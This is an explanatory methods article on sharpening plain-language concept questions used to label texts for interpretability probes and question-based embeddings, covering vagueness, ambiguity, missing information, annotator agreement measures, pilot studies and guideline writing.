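# Sharpening interpretability questions with guidelines, subquestions and worked examples

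## What a concept question is and why vague ones weaken interpretability findings

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained AI model. A large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) turns each word or piece of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, and every layer of the model computes new lists from the previous ones. Researchers call these numbers activations. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers per word-piece. The model develops this way of encoding text during training, without programmers choosing what the numbers stand for, so the encoding is called a learned representation.

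None of the 4,096 numbers is labeled "envy" or "past tense", so a researcher who wants to know whether the model registers envy needs a separate record of which texts contain it. The usual record is a set of answers to a concept question, which is a plain-language question asked about many texts to mark where a concept is present. For example, an annotator, which may be a person or another language model, answers "Does the speaker express envy?" with yes or no for each of several thousand texts, and the researcher compares the answers with the activations. The concept the researcher wants to study is the target concept, and the wording of the question may capture it well or badly. Any later claim about the model depends on the answers, so the claim is uncertain if the question has no clear answer for many of the texts.

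### Labels for a probe, features for an embedding

One of the two main uses of concept questions is to supply labels for a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They defined each concept and had GPT-4o generate pairs of short texts, one with the concept and one without. A second GPT-4o prompt then relabelled every text according to the definition. The researchers refined that prompt until its labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 labels that people had assigned. The envy dataset contained 15,350 texts.

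The researchers then ran each text through the model under study, took the activations at one layer and fitted a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. They read a value above 0.5 as "concept present" and checked the classifier on texts they had not used to fit it. Reasonable accuracy on those texts suggests that the model encodes the concept. This inference assumes, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) states explicitly, that the concept exists in the activations as a direction, meaning some fixed weighted combination of them.

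A probe learns whatever labels it is given, so high accuracy does not show that the labeling rule was the right one. High accuracy is also easy to get. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports linear probes for 164 constructs on saved versions of a model from different points in its training. The median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained model and 0.998 or 0.999 on the trained versions, with at least 145 of the 164 constructs at 0.99 or above. When nearly every probe scores this high, a high score is little evidence that a particular question was well posed. The standard control does not help much here. Abdelwahab and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels, since a sharp fall in accuracy indicates that the real labels have a meaningful connection to the activations. However, an odd rule that an annotator applied consistently would pass that control as easily as a good one.

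The other use is to represent a text by the answers. A text embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, and in most embeddings the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proposed QA-Emb, a method in which each number is a language model's answer to one yes/no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) arranges such questions from general to specific. In a small example from that paper, the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health" becomes [1, 0, 1] for the questions "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?".

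Benara and colleagues tested the method on fMRI recordings, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity, from three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and two smaller language models answered them for stretches of ten words. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the response at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the answers. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses to stories outside the training set. The average correlation across the three listeners was 0.116, 26% higher than for Eng1000, an older readable model with 985 features based on which words occur together. For one listener, a version pruned to 29 questions averaged 0.122, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000.

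The margin of that last comparison is small, but the result is attractive because the whole model consists of 29 English sentences, so anyone can read what it uses. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, took the idea further by treating each question as a theory about the brain. For example, the theory that some areas respond selectively to language about time becomes "Does the input mention time?", and the fitted weights for that question show where in the brain the theory holds. The researchers kept 35 of 606 questions. The same procedure could also explain a language model's activations, as Benara and colleagues suggest.

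Singh and colleagues name the annotating model's ability to answer faithfully as a major limitation, and they expect this limitation to shrink as models improve. They are probably right about questions with definite answers, but a stronger model cannot answer more faithfully when a question's wording leaves the answer open.

### A question without a fixed answer

One of the 29 questions is "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" It ranks tenth by weight, with 0.815 times the top question's importance. Benara and colleagues report that its weights closely resemble the language network, the set of brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. A reader could easily conclude that these areas respond to grammatical complexity.

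One of their prompts contains the fragment "and i just kept on laughing because it was so". School grammar calls a sentence complex if it has a subordinate clause, and "because it was so" begins one, so by that definition the answer is yes. Someone who takes "complex" to mean hard to follow would answer no, since a child could follow it. Someone who counts clauses or levels of nesting would need a threshold, which the question doesn't include. The fragment also breaks off mid-clause, so it isn't a whole sentence. The annotating model still has to return a 1 or a 0 for each of the roughly 150,000 fragments in the stories.

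So the brain map fits several theories. The areas might respond to subordinate clauses, to difficulty, to length, or to whatever else makes those particular models answer yes, and good prediction is not enough to tell which. To reduce computation, Benara and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate the answers to all 674 questions. It matched the original answers only 88.5% of the time, yet the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain that each prediction pools many questions and many fragments, which dampens individual errors. This helps prediction, but it also means that predictive success is weak evidence about the answers to any single question, which is a problem for someone interpreting that question's weights.

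Not every question is this loose. "Does the sentence contain a proper noun?", also among the 29, has a plain answer for most texts.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing information

The laughing fragment has three faults, each of which damages the data differently and needs a different repair.

Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. For example, "She left before the rain started" has one short subordinate clause. Two linguists can agree on every detail of its structure and on what they mean by complexity, but still disagree on whether the sentence is complex enough to count. Such a text is a borderline case, where competent annotators who know all the facts can reasonably answer either way.

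Suppose that 300 of 1,000 texts clearly express envy, 500 clearly do not, and 200 are borderline. A lenient annotator marks 500 texts as yes and a strict one marks 300. A probe trained on either set of labels may do well on new texts labelled by the same annotator, and a paper based on either would report a finding about "envy", though a fifth of the labels differ. If one annotator judges the borderline texts inconsistently, those labels become noise. In an embedding, such noise tends to pull the question's weight towards zero, and a related question may pick up some of the lost weight. Oda and colleagues have to set the boundary as an explicit cut-off, because their trained model outputs the probability of a yes. Performance on their tasks peaked at around 0.3. The wording of the questions gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.5, and they warn that too low a cut-off can widen the gap between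 what the model and a human would count as a yes.

A question is ambiguous when its wording has two readings, though each reading may be sharp. Another of the 29 questions, "Is the sentence a command?", can be about grammatical form or about what the speaker is doing. "Have a nice day" is an imperative but doesn't order anyone to do anything, while "You will be home by ten" has the form of a statement but may well be an order. Once the researcher picks a reading, both sentences have clear answers. Until then, if annotators split between the readings, their labels mix two concepts, and the probe finds the direction that best fits the mixture. If the annotators all take the same reading, the labels look clean but may be for the concept the researcher didn't have in mind, in which case the embedding feature gets the wrong name.

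When information is missing, the concept and the wording may both be fine, but the text lacks the fact needed to answer the question. Take "Does the sentence describe a relationship between people?" and another fragment from the prompts, "he takes too long in there getting the pans from". The narrator may be complaining about a husband, or about a cook whose name nobody knows. An annotator who must answer will either guess from what is typical, which puts their own expectations into the labels, or default to no. Defaulting to no marks the concept as absent when the text doesn't settle the question, so the feature starts to track how explicit a text is.

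*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's ratings of a word change when they see it in context. Its 921 participants rated how strongly a property applies to a word, on a scale from 0 to 6, first for the word alone and then for the word in sentences written to strengthen or weaken the link. For example, a knife suggests harm much more strongly when someone cuts himself with it than when someone chops vegetables. The mean rating was 3.23 for the word alone, 2.67 in the weakening sentences and 4.23 in the strengthening ones. These shifts show that people who rate a word alone are partly guessing how it is used. They do not show how often context matters in ordinary text, because the sentences were written to change the ratings.

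Drawing a line between what counts and what doesn't fixes a vague question, and choosing one reading fixes an ambiguous one. Refining the definition can't supply missing information, so that problem requires more text or an option to answer "cannot tell".

Some wrong answers are the annotator's fault. Benara and colleagues also tried their models on 54 classification datasets. The worst result, near chance, was for "Is the input about math research?". The texts whose correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields such as chemistry, and the models labeled most of them yes because they contained numbers and notation. A mathematical physics paper could be a borderline case, but a chemistry paper with some statistics in it hardly is. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) more generally separates ambiguity in the task, which leads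 careful people and models alike to make errors, from errors specific to one annotator, which better training or prompting can reduce.

### Agreement and validity

Agreement is how often annotators give the same answer. The raw percentage misleads, because annotators who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed share of texts on which two annotators agree, and Aₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio work through an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

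| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so Aₒ is 0.7. Annotator A answers "statement" 30% of the time and B 40% of the time, so by chance both would do so on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the utterances. Both would answer "request" by chance on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The sum gives Aₑ = 0.54, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Although the annotators agree on 70% of the utterances, they achieved only roughly a third of the agreement available beyond chance.

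Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates, as it will for a concept like envy that most texts lack. Artstein and Poesio calculate that with a 95 to 5 split, chance alone yields agreement on 90.5% of the items. An observed agreement of 90% is therefore worse than chance.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The formula works for any number of annotators, even when some answers are missing. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a scale from 0 to 6, answers of 2 and 3 count as a smaller disagreement than answers of 0 and 6.

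Validity is how well the answers match the target concept. Artstein and Poesio treat agreement as a prerequisite for showing validity, since annotators who contradict each other cannot all be right. They add that agreement does not ensure validity, because two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two annotators who mark every imperative as a command could reach a kappa of 1, but a researcher who wanted to study orders would still have the wrong set of texts. Rewriting a question can even raise agreement while lowering validity.

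Low agreement between individual raters doesn't always make their ratings unusable, either. In the study by Kolling and colleagues, agreement between single raters was only 0.40 for words alone and 0.27 and 0.24 for words in sentences, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect. The average of eight raters was much more stable, at 0.84, 0.74 and 0.72. If the property comes in degrees and the researcher can recruit eight raters, the average may be enough. Averaging doesn't help when the design takes a single yes or no per text, as it does for most labels for probes and question-based embeddings. It also doesn't fix an ambiguous question, because when raters read the question in two ways, their average is stable but doesn't measure either reading.

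Xu and colleagues object to relying on any single score. On an ordered scale, they distinguish answers one step from the reference label, which usually reflect a dispute about a boundary, from answers two or more steps away, which suggest that someone has misunderstood the concept. Two sets of labels can have the same kappa but very different proportions of these two kinds of disagreement. Xu and colleagues also warn that pushing agreement past the limit set by the task's ambiguity risks fitting the noise and personal biases in the reference labels.

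### From a concept to a score

Political scientists faced these problems long before interpretability researchers did, because they needed to score countries on contested concepts such as democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels from an idea to a number. The right-hand column applies them to envy.

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The whole range of meanings that people attach to a term | Resentment of a rival, wistful longing, jealousy over a partner, "so envious!" as a compliment |
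| Systematized concept | The specific formulation that a researcher adopts, commonly with an explicit definition | Pain at an advantage that another person has and the speaker lacks |
| Indicator | The procedure for scoring cases | "Does the speaker express envy?", with any instructions for answering |
| Score | The result for each case | Yes for this text, no for that one |

Conceptualization turns the background concept into a systematized one, operationalization develops an indicator for it, and scoring uses the indicator to produce scores. Strange scores may lead a researcher to return to an earlier step and refine the indicator, modify the definition, or reconsider the background concept.

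Sharpening a question is mainly a matter of conceptualization, even when the researcher changes only the wording of the indicator. For example, a new instruction to answer no for jealousy over a partner selects one meaning of envy and drops another, which changes the systematized concept. Other edits, such as a clearer layout or a plainer synonym, refine only the indicator. As a rough test, an edit changes the concept if it would lead an ideal annotator, who already had the full definition and never made mistakes, to answer differently for at least one text.

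Adcock and Collier judge validity against the systematized concept and set disputes about the background concept aside. Their example is whether Mexico before 2000 deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy, which nobody can answer without knowing which definition of democracy is being used. Setting those disputes aside separates arguments about the measure from arguments about the definition, but the choice of definition can still mislead readers. A probe may track "pain at another's advantage" very well, while readers who see "envy" in the paper's title have something wider in mind. Adcock and Collier also hold that the choice is limited, because a scholar who strays outside the usual range of meanings risks being dismissed or misunderstood.

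Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same levels to the evaluation of generative AI, with text that demeans social groups as their running example. They first choose the groups and a definition, then list observable patterns such as equating a group with an animal, and finally turn to annotators and written guidelines. They keep these steps separate because, when nobody writes the definition down, the choices are implicit in the instruments, and people other than machine-learning specialists have little access to them. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), describes two benchmarks that lacked an explicit systematized concept, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own understandings, which may contradict one another.

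QA-Emb skips the same step. GPT-4 wrote the question "Is the sentence grammatically complex?", and the annotating models received it with a fragment of text but no definition of complexity. One version also included a few answered examples, but these were for other questions. The systematized concept therefore depended on how those models answered. Abdelwahab and colleagues, by contrast, gave one written definition of each concept to the model that generated the texts, the model that labelled them and the people who checked the labels. Critics may disagree with their definition of envy, but they can read it and say where it goes wrong.

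## Finding out where a question is unclear before rewriting it

Faults in a concept question are easier to see in the answers than in its wording. Before labelling thousands of texts, a researcher can pilot the question by having several annotators answer it for a few dozen texts. Their disagreements show where the question is unclear, and the causes of those disagreements indicate how to fix it.

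### Running the pilot

A random sample shows how the question works on ordinary texts, but most of those contain no envy, so a sample of 40 might include only one or two hard cases. The researcher should therefore add texts that look difficult, such as compliments ("so envious!") and complaints about an unfaithful partner. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues did this systematically for news about protests. They looked for points on which published definitions conflict, such as whether a strike or a very small crowd counts as a protest, and used code to find texts with those features.

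A pilot that overrepresents difficult texts exaggerates how often annotators disagree, so it helps to record whether each text was chosen as difficult or ordinary. If annotators disagree on 40% of the difficult texts and 4% of the ordinary ones, a pilot with equal numbers of each will show 22% disagreement. The rate for the whole corpus is only about 8% if a tenth of its texts are difficult.

At least two annotators then independently answer the question for every text, using the same instructions that the final annotators will get. Xu and colleagues ran a small test like this with two graduate students who had not helped make the reference labels. The students labelled 40 texts for each of four tasks, in two sittings of 20 texts and without a time limit. The mix of error types looked much the same with 20, 30 or 40 texts, which is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, although each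 text in a sample of 20 accounts for five percentage points.

Language models can help find where a question is unclear, but one model isn't enough. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), several language models compared the same pairs of business models, and the choice of language model determined the outcome in 90% of annotations. A model's answers also don't always vary where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tried 64 versions of a prompt and measured how evenly each model's answers split between the two labels. The answers generally split more evenly on texts that had divided human annotators, but those of Mistral 7B, a small open model, did not. Splits between prompts can suggest which texts to show to people, but they can't replace people's answers.

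Annotators need to be able to answer "yes", "no", "borderline" or, when the text is missing information, "cannot tell". They should explain every answer in one sentence. The explanation can name the missing fact or, if the question has two readings, give the answer under each.

### What a forced choice hides

Many annotation projects allow only one answer per text. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what information this loses. They call it rating indeterminacy when a single annotator considers more than one answer correct. Agreement scores can miss this completely, because if two annotators both find a text borderline and both default to "no", they agree perfectly.

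An alternative is to collect response sets, where the annotator marks every answer that seems reasonable rather than picking one. The response to a yes/no question is then "yes", "no" or "both".

Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question about one text, and 30 say yes and 70 say no. Perhaps the 30 find only yes reasonable and the 70 find only no reasonable. Or perhaps 10 find only yes reasonable, 50 find only no reasonable, and 40 accept both and split evenly when they have to choose. The yes/no data are identical in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many distributions of response sets (the answers each person finds reasonable) can fit the same forced choices. They describe the missing information with β, the probability that someone who chose no would also have accepted yes. In the first case β is 0, and in the second it is 20/70, or about 0.29.

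This matters to a researcher who selects an annotating model by its agreement with human labels. A person and a model may find the same answers reasonable for every text, but their labels will differ if the person answers no when in doubt and the model answers yes. Models vary in how they resolve such doubts. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives estimates of β from 0.1 to 0.53 for different models on one task, judging whether summaries are fluent.

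The published experiments covered 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. For each task, the researchers selected the best model by various measures of agreement with people, then tested how well it filtered out unwanted texts and estimated how common a property was. Models selected by forced choices performed up to 31% worse than models selected by response sets. On the fluency task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

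The existing datasets held only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments, using a range of values for β taken from the models. The results therefore show how badly the selection can go wrong, but not how often it does. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets until the human β reached roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so forced choices may do little harm where people seldom see a second reasonable answer.

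Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a precisely defined "maybe" option, so that everyone who accepts both yes and no responds in the same way. The "borderline" option in a pilot serves this purpose. If a project can't add such an option, they suggest response sets. A researcher who already has many yes/no labels can collect both a yes/no label and a response set for a small share of the texts. In the simulations, 100 such pairs worked nearly as well as collecting response sets for every text.

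### Sorting the disagreements by cause

For each text the annotators disagreed on, the researcher can compare their answers and explanations to look for the likely cause.

| Cause | Typical sign in the pilot | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Annotators describe the text in the same way but draw the line in different places, or answer "borderline" | State where the line falls |
| Ambiguity | The explanations rest on different readings of the question | Choose one reading |
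| Missing information | Annotators answer "cannot tell" and name a missing fact | Provide more text, or keep "cannot tell" as an answer |
| Carelessness | An annotator rejects their own answer on a second look | Retrain or replace the annotator |
| Random variation between runs | A model gives different answers to an identical prompt | Repeat the run and take the majority, or change the model |

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, made a similar list after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers. Their category of ambiguity covers every gap in the instructions, including vagueness, and they call missing information "impossibility". Another category covers answers that depend on the annotator's values or beliefs. People may disagree about a question such as "Is this joke offensive?" even if they all read it the same way, so the researcher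 has to decide whose view to measure.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as annotator error, rejected many annotators' work and declined to pay them. When many annotators disagree, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the texts, and new annotators will have the same trouble.

Carelessness is hard to recognize from labels alone. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

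For one item, annotators had to judge whether a text saying that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each implies that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought it did, another saw a contradiction, and two chose "neither" because they thought the text didn't settle it. The item was less unclear than this use of all three possible labels suggested, because in the second round the first two annotators rejected their own explanations, which left only "neither". Some doubt remained, since two annotators accepted the explanation for the contradiction even though the person who wrote it no longer did.

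The annotators withdrew about 11% of their explanations, and 188 of the 500 items contained an error by this test. Removing the withdrawn labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so carelessness explained some of the disagreement, but far from all of it. Removing the labels that most of the other annotators rejected raised alpha to 0.69, but this also discards minority opinions along with mistakes. These items had already divided earlier annotators, so the rates don't apply to ordinary texts.

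A simpler check is to have each annotator answer some of the questions again after a few weeks. If two annotators each repeat their own answer but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views or read the question differently. If an annotator's answer changes, it may be a random error, or the text may be borderline. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, only 56 of which reported such a check. One of their interviewees cautioned that annotators' understanding of a concept changes as they work, so a changed answer isn't always an error.

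The equivalent check for a model is to run the same prompt again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that models used as judges score the same material inconsistently from run to run. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also produce significantly different labels, especially when the task requires interpretation, and that majority voting only partly stabilizes them.

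Some disagreements have more than one cause. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, has a category for disagreements that follow from an earlier one, and its annotators often found disagreements hard to sort because of such links. For example, two people who disagree about who is speaking in a text will probably also disagree about whether the speaker is envious, even though the envy question isn't at fault. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that people from different groups may interpret ambiguous language in systematically different ways, so ambiguity in the text can look like a difference between annotators.

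Xu and colleagues offer a quicker method than reading the disagreements one by one. If the people in the small test make a certain type of error at rate *h* and the model makes it at rate *m*, they attribute *hm*/(*h* + *m*) to the task and the rest of *m* to the model. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that better models do little to reduce errors caused by ambiguity in the task.

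The conclusion is plausible, but the formula produces much of the stability by itself. If people err on 10% of texts and switching to a better model cuts the model error rate from 40% to 30%, the part attributed to the task falls only from 8% to 7.5%, whatever the cause of the errors. The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model err on the same texts. It may give a rough idea of how hard a task is, but it can't show which part of a question to rewrite.

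### Measuring how much the definition matters

Sorting identifies the faults but doesn't show how many labels depend on how the researcher resolves them. Mamaev and colleagues measured this by having a model label the same texts under competing definitions, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

They took 25 definitions from codebooks and studies, five for protest and four each for assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. They also paraphrased seven of them twice without changing the rules, which made 39 prompts in total. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each text "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate", where "indeterminate" means that the text lacks something the definition requires. The sample was 4,908 news texts for protest and assassination and 600 texts each for hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. They reused the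 assassination texts for terrorism.

For any two prompts *d* and *d′*, the disagreement rate is the share of texts that receive different labels:

δ(d, d′) = (1/n) Σᵤ 1[y(u, d) ≠ y(u, d′)]

Here *n* is the number of texts with labels from both prompts, y(u, d) is the model's label for text *u* under prompt *d*, and the expression 1[…] equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Mamaev and colleagues use this rate to calculate three quantities:

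- **Definition sensitivity** is the average rate over all pairs of competing definitions. Five definitions of protest make 10 pairs, and four definitions of any other concept make 6.
- **The paraphrase floor** is the average rate over pairs of wordings of the same definition.
- **The repeat floor** is the rate between two runs of an identical prompt.

The floors account for labels that change after any edit, or with no edit at all. Each cell in the results below gives definition sensitivity, then the paraphrase floor, both as percentages of texts.

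| Concept | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Sensitivity ranged from 2.9% to 61.0% and the floor from 1.4% to 22.2%. In every case, sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor. The models' explanations suggest that the rules caused many of the changes. For example, one text described about a dozen people gathering outside a high school to demand a school board member's resignation. All three models included it under a definition that requires three participants and excluded it under one that requires 50, citing the 50-person minimum.

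Such rules can determine the size of a dataset. Qwen labeled 5.5% of the 3,249 protest texts as protests under one definition and 66.1% under another. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labor strikes in the 2024 edition of its rules. Under the new edition, Gemma switched 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way.

Mamaev and colleagues estimated the repeat floor only for Sonnet, from 182 labels. For protest it was 5.0%, well below the paraphrase floor of 12.0%. For assassination it was 12.2%, about the same as the paraphrase floor of 12.1%, so a new wording changed no more labels than running the prompt again. They assumed a repeat floor of zero for Gemma and Qwen, which ran with their randomness setting at zero.

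### Why fake news reached 61.0%

The highest figure in the table is weak evidence of how definitions of fake news apply to individual texts. Some of the definitions depend on facts about the news outlet, such as how it checks its stories, but the texts were single-sentence claims that didn't contain those facts. Sonnet responded by giving nearly all the texts the same label, which depended on the prompt. It answered "exclude" under one definition and "indeterminate" under two others. Under the fourth, it answered "indeterminate" for four of the twelve batches of texts and "exclude" for the other eight.

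These labels account for the whole result. Of the six pairs of definitions, two give different labels for every text, two for about 67%, one for about 33% and one for none, which averages to 61%. The floor of 22.2% comes from the same four batches. Both paraphrases of the fourth definition produced "exclude" for every text, so each differs from the original on a third of the texts but not from the other paraphrase. When Sonnet labelled one of the four batches again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude", so the effective sample was twelve batches rather than 600 texts.

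A pilot with a "cannot tell" option would expose this problem early. If most answers under a definition are "cannot tell", the researcher needs longer texts or a different definition before comparing anything. Forcing a yes or no would hide how many texts are unclear. Under one definition of protest, Gemma labelled 63.2% of the texts indeterminate, so the rule for converting those labels to yes or no could change the share of protests by up to 63.2 percentage points.

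### Reading the two numbers

A researcher studying envy could write three defensible definitions, paraphrase one twice and run all five prompts on the pilot texts. If the definitions disagree on 35% of texts and the paraphrases on 8%, the choice of definition affects the results much more than the wording does. The researcher must choose a definition for a reason and report it, and should check whether the study's conclusion changes under the others. The right definition depends on the target concept and can't be determined from the disagreement rates.

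If the figures are 9% and 8%, the choice of definition matters little more than its wording. Mamaev and colleagues think the model is then probably using the notion of the concept it learned in training instead of the definition in the prompt. Alternatively, the pilot may contain few texts on which the definitions conflict. Adding a few texts written so that the definitions give different labels would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that applies the definitions should change its labels on those texts.

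If both figures are high, say 35% and 25%, the labels are too unstable for a fair comparison, and the prompt needs work first. A further check is possible when one definition only adds a requirement to another, because every text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. Of the texts the models included under the stricter definition of assassination, they also included 90.4% to 95.5% under the looser one. The rest must be mistakes under one definition or the other.

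A low sensitivity can also mislead when the concept is rare. Sonnet's sensitivity for hate speech was only 2.9%, but there was little room for disagreement because it included only 0.7% to 3.3% of the texts, depending on the definition. That is about 4 to 20 of the 600 texts, so a probe for hate speech would have five times as many positive examples under the loosest definition as under the strictest. For a rare concept such as hate speech or envy, it is more informative to calculate the disagreement over only the texts that at least one definition includes.

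## Writing a guideline that settles the unclear cases

Once a pilot has shown where annotators disagree and why, the researcher has to decide how to answer the question for each kind of unclear text and write those decisions into a guideline. Much of the research on how well guidelines work comes from political science, where they are called codebooks and usually cover several categories at once.

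Unwritten decisions don't help anyone outside the team. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for sorting statements about European Council summits into categories such as credit-claiming and blame-shifting. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached only about 0.43. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but part of the gap probably comes from conventions that the original team settled in discussion and never wrote down. A language model that labels texts from a prompt also lacks any conventions left out of its written instructions.

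### What goes into a guideline

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) recommends a fixed format for each category: a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs, "negative clarifications" of what doesn't, and examples of both. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, for instance, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent. Under a negative clarification, clashes between students and the police go in another category.

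Halterman and Keith put three existing codebooks into this format and compared the results using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. On reports of protests in the United States, the new format raised the scores of two small models from 0.48 and 0.51 to 0.61 and 0.65. On sentences from party manifestos, which had 142 possible categories, the format made almost no difference.

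A concept question also needs rules about what annotators are judging, how much they may infer, and what to do when the text lacks a necessary fact. A guideline for "Does the speaker express envy?" could look like this:

| Part | Example for envy | Fault it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Envy is resentment or discontent at an advantage that another person seems to have and that the speaker lacks and wants. | Ambiguity |
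| Inclusion and exclusion rules | Count mild bitterness about a colleague's promotion. Don't count admiration, "so envious!" as a compliment, or fear of losing a partner. | Vagueness, and any ambiguity the definition leaves |
| Unit being judged | Judge the speaker's own feelings, using the whole message. | Ambiguity |
| Inference allowed | Answer yes if envy is the most natural explanation of the speaker's words, even if they name no feeling. | Vagueness |
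| Missing information | Answer "cannot tell" if the text doesn't show whether the speaker lacks the advantage. | Missing information, by keeping guesses out of the labels |

The definition selects one meaning of the word but rarely sets a precise boundary. "Discontent" could cover anything from lasting bitterness to a passing sigh, so the guideline needs inclusion and exclusion rules to specify which cases count. The disagreements from the pilot show which rules are worth writing.

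Exclusion rules are especially important for yes/no questions, because the annotator doesn't see the neighbouring categories. Halterman and Keith point out that a model shown only the definition of assassination might count a drone strike, although the full codebook has a separate category for drone assassinations. An annotator who sees only the envy question likewise has no separate category for jealousy.

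The unit has two parts, the person whose feelings count and the stretch of text to read. "Anna never forgave her sister for getting the house" describes Anna's envy, not the speaker's. The stretch of text needs particular care in interpretability work. If annotators read a whole paragraph but the activations come from the end of its first sentence, the labels may depend on words the model had not yet processed.

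The guideline should limit how much annotators may infer, as the envy dataset of Abdelwahab and colleagues shows. The researchers removed every text that contained a form of "envy" or "jealous", so their annotators often had to infer the feeling. In their prompt, they asked whether a text implies envy but didn't specify how strong the implication must be. In one of the positive texts, someone scrolls through another person's flawless selfies and closes the laptop, "suppressing a sigh". A strict annotator would answer no because the text names no feeling, and a lenient one would answer yes.

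A rule for missing information makes annotators treat texts that lack the needed details the same way. The researcher still has to decide whether "cannot tell" counts as a no or removes the text from the dataset, and should report that choice.

When a guideline leaves these things open, a model may judge by whatever is easy to detect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that a model given an underspecified concept substitutes surface features, such as fluent or promotional language, for what the researcher meant.

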